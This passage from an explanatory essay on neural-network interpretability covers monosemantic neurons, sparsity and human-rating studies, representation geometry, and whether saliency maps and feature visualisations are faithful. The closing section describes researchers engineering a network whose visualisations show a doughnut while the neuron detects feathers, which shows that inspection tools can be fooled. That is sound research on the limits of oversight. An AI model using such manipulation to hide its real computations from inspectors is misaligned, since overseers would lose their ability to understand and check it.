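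Cammarata discourages readers from relying on the percentages, explaining in a footnote that they depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. He removed the score from a draft but restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

### Loose definitions, missing tests and connections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

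*The Beauty of Something Grown*, the Hyperdimensional essay mentioned earlier, uses a made-up neuron to support Cammarata, but the example also illustrates the danger. The neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until one learns that all of them are produced in Italy. That could be a real discovery or a coincidence, because a patient person can find something in common among almost any five objects. The description can be tested on things it was not based on. If the neuron ignores Italian furniture and responds to French tiles, the description is wrong.

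Researchers also use "single meaning" in different senses. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes five criteria. A unit may respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role in the computation, or resist being split into smaller parts. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper argues that only the last two define a single meaning, so a unit must correspond to one variable that matters in the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. The V shape gives 4e:55 a short description. The revision of 30 October makes it more likely that splitting the neuron into a cat part and a car part would explain InceptionV1 better, but the question is still open.

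Cammarata responds to the charge of looseness by saying that the exact threshold matters less than why things share a neuron. He now thinks of a neuron as controlling which signals pass to the next part of the network, which he says makes whether it has one meaning "almost the wrong question". This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to study networks, but it also makes the 90% figure less important, because that figure is about whether neurons have one meaning.

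Christopher Potts, who had defended interpretability against its sceptics, objected that there was no rigorous evaluation. Cammarata had called the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and had promised a technical paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It reports several tests on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that don't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a single concept.

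They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, contribute little to the model's performance. Next they traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

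AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could also predict the neuron's strong activations. Switching a neuron off damages the predictions of the model that contains it, and replacing the neuron's activations with ones predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model given the description could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

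The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because nearly all random text has nothing to do with Colorado, and even the vague description "American states" would score well against it. The 73% is harder to achieve, because the description must be accurate enough to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each word, and wrong predictions harm the model. However, it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also claim less than the title of the first essay suggests. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their results do not show that every neuron means one thing.

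All of the sparsity figures come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a LessWrong user called inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed about 7.8%, or 320 of the 4,096 neurons available at each layer and word. The models in Google's Gemma 3 family needed between 21.5% and 37.9%. A description of only the strongest few per cent of activations would leave out much more in Gemma than in Qwen.

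Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters, argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that how readable a neuron is depends on the prompts researchers study, whereas interpretability was originally meant to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that looks like a clean V detector on ImageNet might do something else on X-rays or satellite pictures.

Another objection is that even a perfectly readable list of neurons leaves out how they work together. HeadTopics attributes this point to Nanda, while SingularityHub attributes it to another researcher, Hilton. Someone who knows that one neuron detects wheels and another detects windows still doesn't know how the network combines them to detect a car, or how it responds to a picture of a bus. Cammarata replies that he uses connections to check what each neuron does, and the technical paper defines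 a neuron's role by its connections. But the percentages in the audits cover only neurons, and no corresponding figure exists for the share of a network's computation that people can follow. Researchers could also understand each neuron and still miss a harmful combination of them.

An independent study supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the model's running total, instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when it is active for two seemingly unrelated questions. One is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the Gospels, the fourth of which was written by John.

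Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can only push the running total forwards or backwards along one fixed direction. If it served two unrelated concepts on the same side of its range, it should add some of both whenever it was active, so the low figure counts against arbitrary mixing. They also found that making a model forget a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent things related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable. However, they studied language models, which choose among words, and the output of a neuron in the middle of DINOv3 has no word like "John" to show what it represents.

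### Retraining as a test

Superposition and recursive generalisation predict different results from retraining the same network with different starting weights. If superposition is right, the network packs unrelated concepts together because they rarely appear at the same time. Many packings would then work about equally well, so a new run should pair cat faces with something else. If recursive generalisation is right, meanings branch out from related ones, so similar pairs should keep coming back.

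A researcher could train 20 copies of InceptionV1 that differ only in their starting weights, find the neurons in each that respond strongly to cat faces, and record what else activates them. Superposition tends to pair cat faces with things that seldom appear in the same picture as a cat, so the researcher should compare two candidates that appear with cats equally rarely. One should resemble a cat's face in outline, such as a pointed car front, and the other should not, such as a round clock. If the cat-face neurons also respond to car fronts in many more of the copies than they do to clocks, that favours recursive generalisation. If the numbers of copies are about equal, that favours superposition. People or programs should judge resemblance before they see which pairs the networks formed.

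The experiment could also check whether later neurons undo the mixing. Under superposition, the network still needs a way to tell cats from cars, so some later neurons should combine 4e:55 with other neurons to separate the two, and disrupting that combination should make the network confuse them. If later neurons instead use the V shape itself, they should respond to a drawn V much as they do to a cat or a car with the same outline. One network could show both results in different neurons.

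InceptionV1 is small, so retraining it 20 times takes little compute. Retraining a network the size of DINOv3 that many times would take a lot, so researchers will probably have to rely on copies saved during a single training run. With those, they can at least see whether a neuron's second meaning developed from its first.

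## Whether larger models and more data are easier to interpret

Networks trained on billions of web images might be easier or harder to interpret than the much smaller InceptionV1, and there are decent reasons to expect either.

The hopeful argument starts with regularities in the pictures, such as animals having heads and legs, shadows falling away from the light, and colours shading into one another. A network with a limited number of weights can't memorise billions of pictures separately, so it has to learn such regularities to lower its error. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes training as a pressure that forces a network's internal structure to mirror that of the world. People's concepts follow many of the same regularities, so the features of a large enough network ought to look familiar.

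In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if their architectures and training tasks differ. If so, a feature understood in one large network should have a counterpart in the next, though not necessarily in a single neuron, because two networks can represent the same pictures as similar even when their individual neurons differ. Suppose one network has a neuron a₁ for redness and a neuron a₂ for roundness, and another has the neurons 0.71(a₁ + a₂) and 0.71(a₁ − a₂). Apart from rounding, the distance between any two pictures is the same in both networks, so by this measure they have converged completely. But a person could describe each neuron of the first network in one word and would probably call both neurons of the second polysemantic.

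Lillicrap and Kording's point that the visual world is full of arbitrary facts suggests the opposite, that larger models trained on more data will be harder to interpret. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs to know about snouts and fur, but one that learns from Instagram can also lower its error by learning about camera lenses, fonts, fashions and regularities that nobody has named. Both arguments could be right, because the real structure of the world may be too intricate for people to follow.

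### Choosing between two pictures

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested on nine networks whether larger models and more training data make networks easier to interpret. They had two reasons to think that scale might help. Networks trained on more pictures make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on similar features. Larger networks also have more neurons, so fewer unrelated features have to share a neuron.

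In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

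Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, whichever network the neuron came from. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with InceptionV1, and slightly worse with the most recent designs. Neither the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, nor the similarity of their decisions to people's made a difference to these scores. Synthetic feature visualisations helped participants less than photographs did for every network.

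The 80% accuracy also overstates how well participants understood the neurons, because the two new pictures came from the extreme ends of each neuron's range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme pictures, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were feature visualisations. Participants had learned what kinds of pictures activate a neuron most strongly, which is only a small part of how it behaves.

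In the two CLIP networks, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in networks with the same architectures trained only on ImageNet, a smaller dataset. Training on more data may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. But CLIP was also trained on a different task, so the data may not be the cause.

A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) exposed a flaw in the test. The experiment replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should then have had to guess, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a network called ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use elimination, because if the pictures that barely activate a neuron show corn,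 a new picture of corn is probably the wrong choice.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and this transformer scored 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 scores lower, with 23 points to the transformer's 27 or so. The other seven networks have no such baseline, so their order is uncertain. Scale could therefore have a modest benefit that doesn't show up in the 2023 data, but probably not a large one.

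### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that nobody can solve by elimination and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two were trained on labeled images, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were the vision foundation models DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP (a variant of CLIP from Google), which are the same size as ViT-B, with roughly 90 million weights each.

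The participants judged features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. Each autoencoder produced 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S) from the network's last layer that represents the picture. For each of 559 varied ImageNet pictures, Colin and colleagues tested the three features that contributed most to the network's classification. This let them compare features that have similar roles in different networks.

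For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responded. A program made the heatmaps by hiding random parts of a picture and recording how the activation changed. In the localizability task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 of the more than 15,000 responses, from the 377 participants who passed their checks.

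A click's score depends on p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for the map's average value:

score = 0.5·p/m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot with average activation therefore scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. If a feature is compact, most pixels are below average and m might be 0.8. A click on a spot with higher activation than 90% of the pixels then scores 0.75. For a spread-out feature with m = 0.5, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

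People who clicked at random would average 0.35 on the compact feature, not 0.5. Four clicks in five would fall below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the fifth would score 0.75. So the formula scores compact features slightly too low, which matters because networks with compact features did best.

Semanticity has two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs, measured with a CLIP model, which compares text with pictures. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and unrelated pairs of descriptions and crops averaged 0.19. Agreement is how similarly different people describe the same feature.

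| Network | Training | Localizability (0 to 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervision | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervision | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Image-text matching | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Image-text matching | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

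All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B on localizability and on both semanticity scores. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although these were the hardest to locate and participants agreed least on what they meant. An engineer who finds DINOv2's features easy to name may well be naming them wrongly.

Some of these gaps depend on the method used to make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind. The autoencoders also add uncertainty, because only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared when the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different starting point. Counting only the features that reappeared changed each network's localizability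 by at most about 3 points, and both label-trained networks stayed ahead.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of size, because five of the six networks are equally large. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist, close or reverse in bigger networks. The foundation models also differ from ViT-B in both training task and data, so these scores don't show which of the two made their features harder to interpret.

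### What the easier networks have in common

Colin and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how interpretable a network is and how well it classifies ImageNet images, outlines objects or tells apart the objects in a scene. They conclude that a network's ability has nothing to do with its interpretability, which is a stronger claim than their data support. With six networks, only a very strong correlation would reach significance, and even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and outlining objects did not. The data rule out a strong tendency for better networks to be easier to interpret, but they fit a moderate trade-off about as well as no relationship.

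Two other properties did go with higher scores. One is locality, the degree to which a feature responds in a small part of the picture. For a heatmap with n pixels, the measure is

H = (√n − s)/(√n − 1)

where s is the sum of the pixel values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If a map has four pixels and all the activity is in one of them, s = 1 and H = 1. Activity spread equally over two pixels gives 0.59, and over all four it gives 0. The correlation between average locality and interpretability was 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

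These correlations are less independent than they look, because the researchers used the same heatmaps to measure locality, score the clicks and choose the crops for plausibility. Agreement mostly avoids this problem because it only compares people's words, but its correlation is the weakest of the three. The explanation is still sensible, since a feature that responds to a dog's ear gives a person something definite to name, while one that responds across half a picture leaves them guessing what it responds to.

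DINOv3 supports this explanation, since it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. The loss term added to preserve object outlines may also have made its features clearer.

The other property is agreement with people about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. This agreement correlated with all three interpretability scores at about 0.85 on one dataset, but the correlations were weaker and not significant on the other. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, didn't predict interpretability.

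Colin and colleagues cite work by Fabian Gröger and others that found nearly all networks agree closely with people at a fine-grained level. This fits a limited version of Huh's hypothesis, in which networks converge on small visual differences. Networks differ more in how they group things broadly, and this broad grouping seems to be what matters for whether people can understand the features.

### Opposites, mixtures and curves in DINOv2

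*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined DINOv2's features. DINOv2 describes each image patch with 768 numbers, and the paper's sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers using at most about 8 of 32,000 features. Many of the features give reason for optimism about interpretability. A simple readout of DINOv2, trained to estimate distance, relied on converging lines, shadows and changes in texture. Humans also use these cues to see depth, though nobody had taught DINOv2 about depth.

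Other features are stranger. One of the most important for recognising a rabbit is active all over the picture except on the rabbit, and vanishes if the rabbit is removed. Fel and colleagues call this an "Elsewhere" feature and found similar ones for many other categories. A map of which parts of the picture make the feature vanish when hidden covers the rabbit, but a map of where the feature is active covers the background. A person who saw only the second map would naturally conclude that the network recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

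The features also don't fit the standard view, in which a network represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions and uses only a few at a time. Some pairs of features, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in opposite directions, so a single line represents a scale from one to the other. Three features that encode a patch's position are active in every image. Features that serve the same task cluster together more than they would under the standard view.

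Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 builds up each patch from several mixtures. One mixture might place the patch among animals, as mostly rabbit with a little cat, while another places it among colours and a third among textures. In symbols, a patch's activations are

x = (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) + (u₁b₁ + u₂b₂ + …) + …

where the a's are reference points of one kind, such as animals, and the b's of another, such as colours. The shares in each bracket are never negative and add up to 1. Transformers have the right machinery for this, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of its inputs with weights that add up to 1, and the network then adds up the outputs of the heads. The proposal is called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the geometer's name for adding shapes in this way.

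The evidence for it is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues stress. Mixtures of only ten reference points per picture reproduced DINOv2's activations about as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. But the mixtures had an advantage, because their reference points came from the picture itself, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all pictures. Other geometries could also produce similar results.

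If the hypothesis is right, nobody can recover the separate mixtures from one layer's activations alone. Suppose one head contributes a number between 0 and 1 and another a number between 0 and 2. Their sums fill the range from 0 to 3, but so would the sums of two heads that each contribute between 0 and 1.5. Someone who sees only the sums can't tell the two cases apart. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at earlier layers and at the attention weights, where the parts are still separate.

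Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's possible positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly over the hills. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place. A method that assumes straight lines would have missed this structure, even though it represents something as simple as a position along a track.

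Goodfire found a curve in a language model along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder had split this curve into 23 features with labels such as "words beginning with 'Port'" and "Norwegian terms", but none of the labels was about rhyme.

This matters for Colin and colleagues' results because they measured individual autoencoder features. If foundation models represent more of the world as curves and mixtures than label-trained networks do, their features would look less clear even if a better tool could make the models just as easy to interpret. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap, but a low score on these tests shows only that people can't read a network with present tools.

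### Growing less like primate vision

Another way to test whether scale leads to human-like features is to compare networks with animal vision. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to monkeys, and record neurons in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that helps to recognise objects. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each neuron's responses, then check how well it predicts that neuron's responses to new pictures.

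For years, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted these neurons better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that the trend reversed once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that point, the best networks could explain around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. A second set of recordings and several hundred networks gave a similar pattern. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that is more accurate than people on a corrected version of ImageNet, predicts the monkeys' neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

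Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of pictures that are most useful for recognising an object. Beyond a certain accuracy, the more accurate a network was, the more it relied on other parts, such as background texture. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the marked parts, they became more like people and predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better. Gradient descent can evidently find more human-like solutions if the loss rewards them, but web data alone hasn't produced them in the most accurate networks.

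This doesn't show that scale caused the reversal. Among the more accurate networks, neither the number of weights nor the size of the training set explained which ones more closely resembled primates. A network can also be unlike a monkey without being hard to understand. Colin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.14) between how much a network relies on the same parts of a picture as people do and how well people can locate its features. A network could rely on exactly the same parts as a person and still encode them in an unfamiliar way.

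### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest case of a messy solution to a simple problem comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by turning every pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and the site made small random changes to the networks behind them to produce the next generation. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

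In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started a network with the same layout from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw that skull. The two skulls look identical. Each network's only input is a position in the image, so a single picture can show everything a neuron does. This is impossible for a network whose inputs are photographs.

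The networks have little in common internally. The evolved one represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and has neurons for the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one of its weights can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has irregular patterns with no visible symmetry until the final layer, and changing any one of its weights only distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several places, and "entangled", because it mixes things that should be independent.

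The V-shaped function |x| is a much smaller example of the difference. It can be written as k·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, or as w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x) with w₁ = w₂ = 1. Both formulas give the same outputs, but only the first contains the symmetry as a single fact that a person could find. Raising k to 1.2 makes both arms of the V steeper, while raising w₁ to 1.2 makes only the right arm steeper and breaks the symmetry.

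In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks for this function on its right half alone, alternating between a slightly different slope and the old one. Networks they had built by hand to represent the symmetry kept the left half largely intact, while ordinary trained networks lost much more of it. Evolved Picbreeder networks also retained more than trained copies did.

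Kumar and colleagues present these results as a challenge to "representational optimism", the belief that more data and computing power produce good internal structure on their own. The results are a good counterexample to the idea that correct outputs prove good internal structure, but they are weak evidence about DINOv3. The trained network was trained on one picture, so learning that skulls in general are symmetric would not have helped it. The evolved network also had information that the finished skull picture doesn't contain, because generations of visitors had kept the pictures that varied in interesting ways.

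Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on trillions of skulls might learn the symmetry or might just accumulate more fragments. Their evidence about large models comes from the models' behaviour. In spring 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's, which suggests that it had no general procedure for adding a thumb. An earlier failure disappeared with scale. GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, and GPT-4 could do both. They can't say whether GPT-4 had learned one method of adding or just more cases.

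Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder either. When other researchers evolved networks towards a fixed target picture, without visitors choosing, the networks were bloated too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained much more orderly networks with gradient descent by changing the loss. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network for activations that were hard to compress. A network trained with this penalty draws nearly the same butterfly as one trained without it, but its neurons follow the butterfly's shape much better. So far they have tried the method only on small networks, and don't know how it would affect a foundation model.

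### Narrower neurons in larger models

Work on language models seems to suggest the opposite, that neurons in larger models each respond to fewer kinds of thing. Cammarata's audits might suggest this too, but his figures for an old model and a much newer one are counts of different things.

*Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The paper examines language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion, focusing on "Rosetta neurons", which respond in much the same way in several independently trained models. The Rosetta neurons became more selective as the models grew, and more of them had a single meaning. The other neurons showed no such improvement.

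The number of Rosetta neurons also grew more slowly than the total number of neurons. If it grew as the total to the power 0.7 (a made-up exponent), a model with ten times as many neurons would have about five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would halve. A large model could then contain more clear neurons than a small one and still be harder to interpret on average. This also gives Huh's hypothesis some support at the level of single neurons, but only for a share of neurons that shrinks as networks grow.

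These results are compatible with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who drew neurons at random. As a network grows, a random sample contains fewer of the neurons that become clearer, so the average score can stay flat while the best neurons improve. Zimmermann and colleagues' largest network, with 89 million weights, was also far smaller than the models in which Dravid and colleagues saw the trend.

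Colin and colleagues tested combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons, and combinations could be hard to interpret even in a network whose individual neurons are clear. The choice of unit may matter less in language models, where Arora and colleagues found that neurons give about as sparse a description as autoencoder features, but no one has shown this for DINOv3 or CLIP.

The tasks also differ. A neuron is narrow if it responds to few things, whether or not anyone can say what they are. A neuron that responds only to one species of orchid is narrower than one that responds to flowers, but most participants in an online experiment could name only the second. Neurons in language models are also easier to describe, because the text that activates them often contains the description, whereas someone looking at nine photographs has to supply the words.

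A direct test would train models of several sizes with the same recipe and give people the same tasks for randomly chosen neurons, Rosetta neurons and autoencoder features. Existing studies vary the model size, data, training task or unit of description, usually more than one at a time.

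## Whether explanations show what the network really computes

People can agree on what a feature responds to and still be wrong about what the network does with it. A faithful explanation describes what the network computes, while a plausible one only has to look right to a person. The two are easy to confuse for images because people already know what the image shows. A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing whether or not the network used that part of the image.

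### Three stripe detectors

Suppose a tiny network has to recognise zebras from a single input s, which is 1 if the picture contains stripes and 0 if it doesn't. Three neurons, a, b and c, each copy s, and the output is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − 0·c)

A striped picture gives 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 − 0 = 1, and a plain one gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 1 − 1 = 0. All three neurons correlate perfectly with stripes, so anyone looking at the pictures that activate them would call each a stripe detector.

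| Change to the network | Output for a striped picture | Output for a plain picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| c held at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a held at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b held at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c held at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a held at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing c changes no output because the network gives it a weight of zero, and removing a changes none because b does the same job. To see that the network uses a but not c, one has to switch the neurons on in a plain picture or remove a and b together.

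Researchers have four main ways to catch a false explanation. They can apply the same method to an untrained network, and if the explanation comes out the same, it can't describe anything the network learned. They can remove or activate the part being explained and check whether the output changes as expected. They can use the explanation to predict responses to held-out images, which weren't used to produce it. They can also repeat the analysis with different images or a slightly different method and check whether the explanation is stable.

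Each test can mislead. The removal test misses a neuron that has a backup, as the table shows. A method that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. An unstable method can also be correct each time, since a and b are equally good answers to the question of which single neuron is enough to detect stripes.

### Heat maps of networks with random weights

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a picture by how much they supposedly mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind computes ∂S/∂x for every pixel x, which is how fast the class score S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the layers. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two pictures.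 GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures, which requires memorising them. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

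The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values in its maps broke down almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird remained visible for much longer. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for a real explanation.

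These results depend partly on the pictures used in the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. When a picture shows one object on an empty background, a heat map has little else to highlight, so a sensible map and a meaningless one may look alike. Researchers still use the 2018 check on new designs, including a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing the check shows that a method's maps depend somehow on the network's weights, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right parts of the picture.

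### Different behaviour, same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues later proved, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), that some popular methods can't reliably answer the questions people use them for. They studied methods that give each input feature a number, its attribution, and that satisfy two conditions. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some baseline, such as a black picture. Linearity requires that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, satisfy both.

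This problem arises even with one feature. Let x be the brightness of a single pixel, with a current value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0.5) − f(0). Model A computes 0.8x. Model B's output rises as 1.5x until x = 0.4, then falls by 2 per unit of brightness.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Attribution | Gradient at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
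| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −2 |

Brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's, but the pixel gets the same positive attribution in both. The plain gradient distinguishes the two, at least for small changes.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a given input. A coin toss is right half the time in each case, so the two success rates add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total, provided the models can represent simple functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks can.

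This result covers the worst case, which trained networks might happen to avoid. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output. On image data, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did the plain gradient and two other methods. But the features were single pixels, and people usually read a heat map for whole regions, such as the bird or the branch. A method that fails on pixels could still be useful for regions. The researchers recommend defining the question first, then changing the relevant feature many times and observing the output directly.

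*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the proof was checked in the programming language Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the earlier toy example, training could produce a network that relied mostly on the fish or one that relied mostly on the angler's fingers. A faithful ranking has to put the fish first for one network and the fingers first for the other, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. An explanation of one particular network can still be correct, but the result is a problem for people who treat that explanation as a fact about fish, or about every network trained the same way.

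### A feather detector that looks like a doughnut

Feature visualisations give people some information about how a network responds to real pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) measured how well people could predict a network's activations after seeing examples. With feature visualisations, which are synthetic images, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 65% when they saw only one synthetic image. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs that strongly activated the same part of the network than with synthetic images. The advantage of photographs held in most layers, for experts as well as lay people.

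A visualisation can also be completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They started with an existing feather neuron F and doughnut neuron D, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic pictures that arise during visualisation. The wiring amounts to

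B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The classifier's job is easy, because visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

The researchers applied this trick to every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1. They could shuffle the layer's visualisations at will, or make them show the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick needs no classifier. Visualisations activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so the trick adds neurons that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. This made all 512 visualisations in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing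 the network's accuracy.

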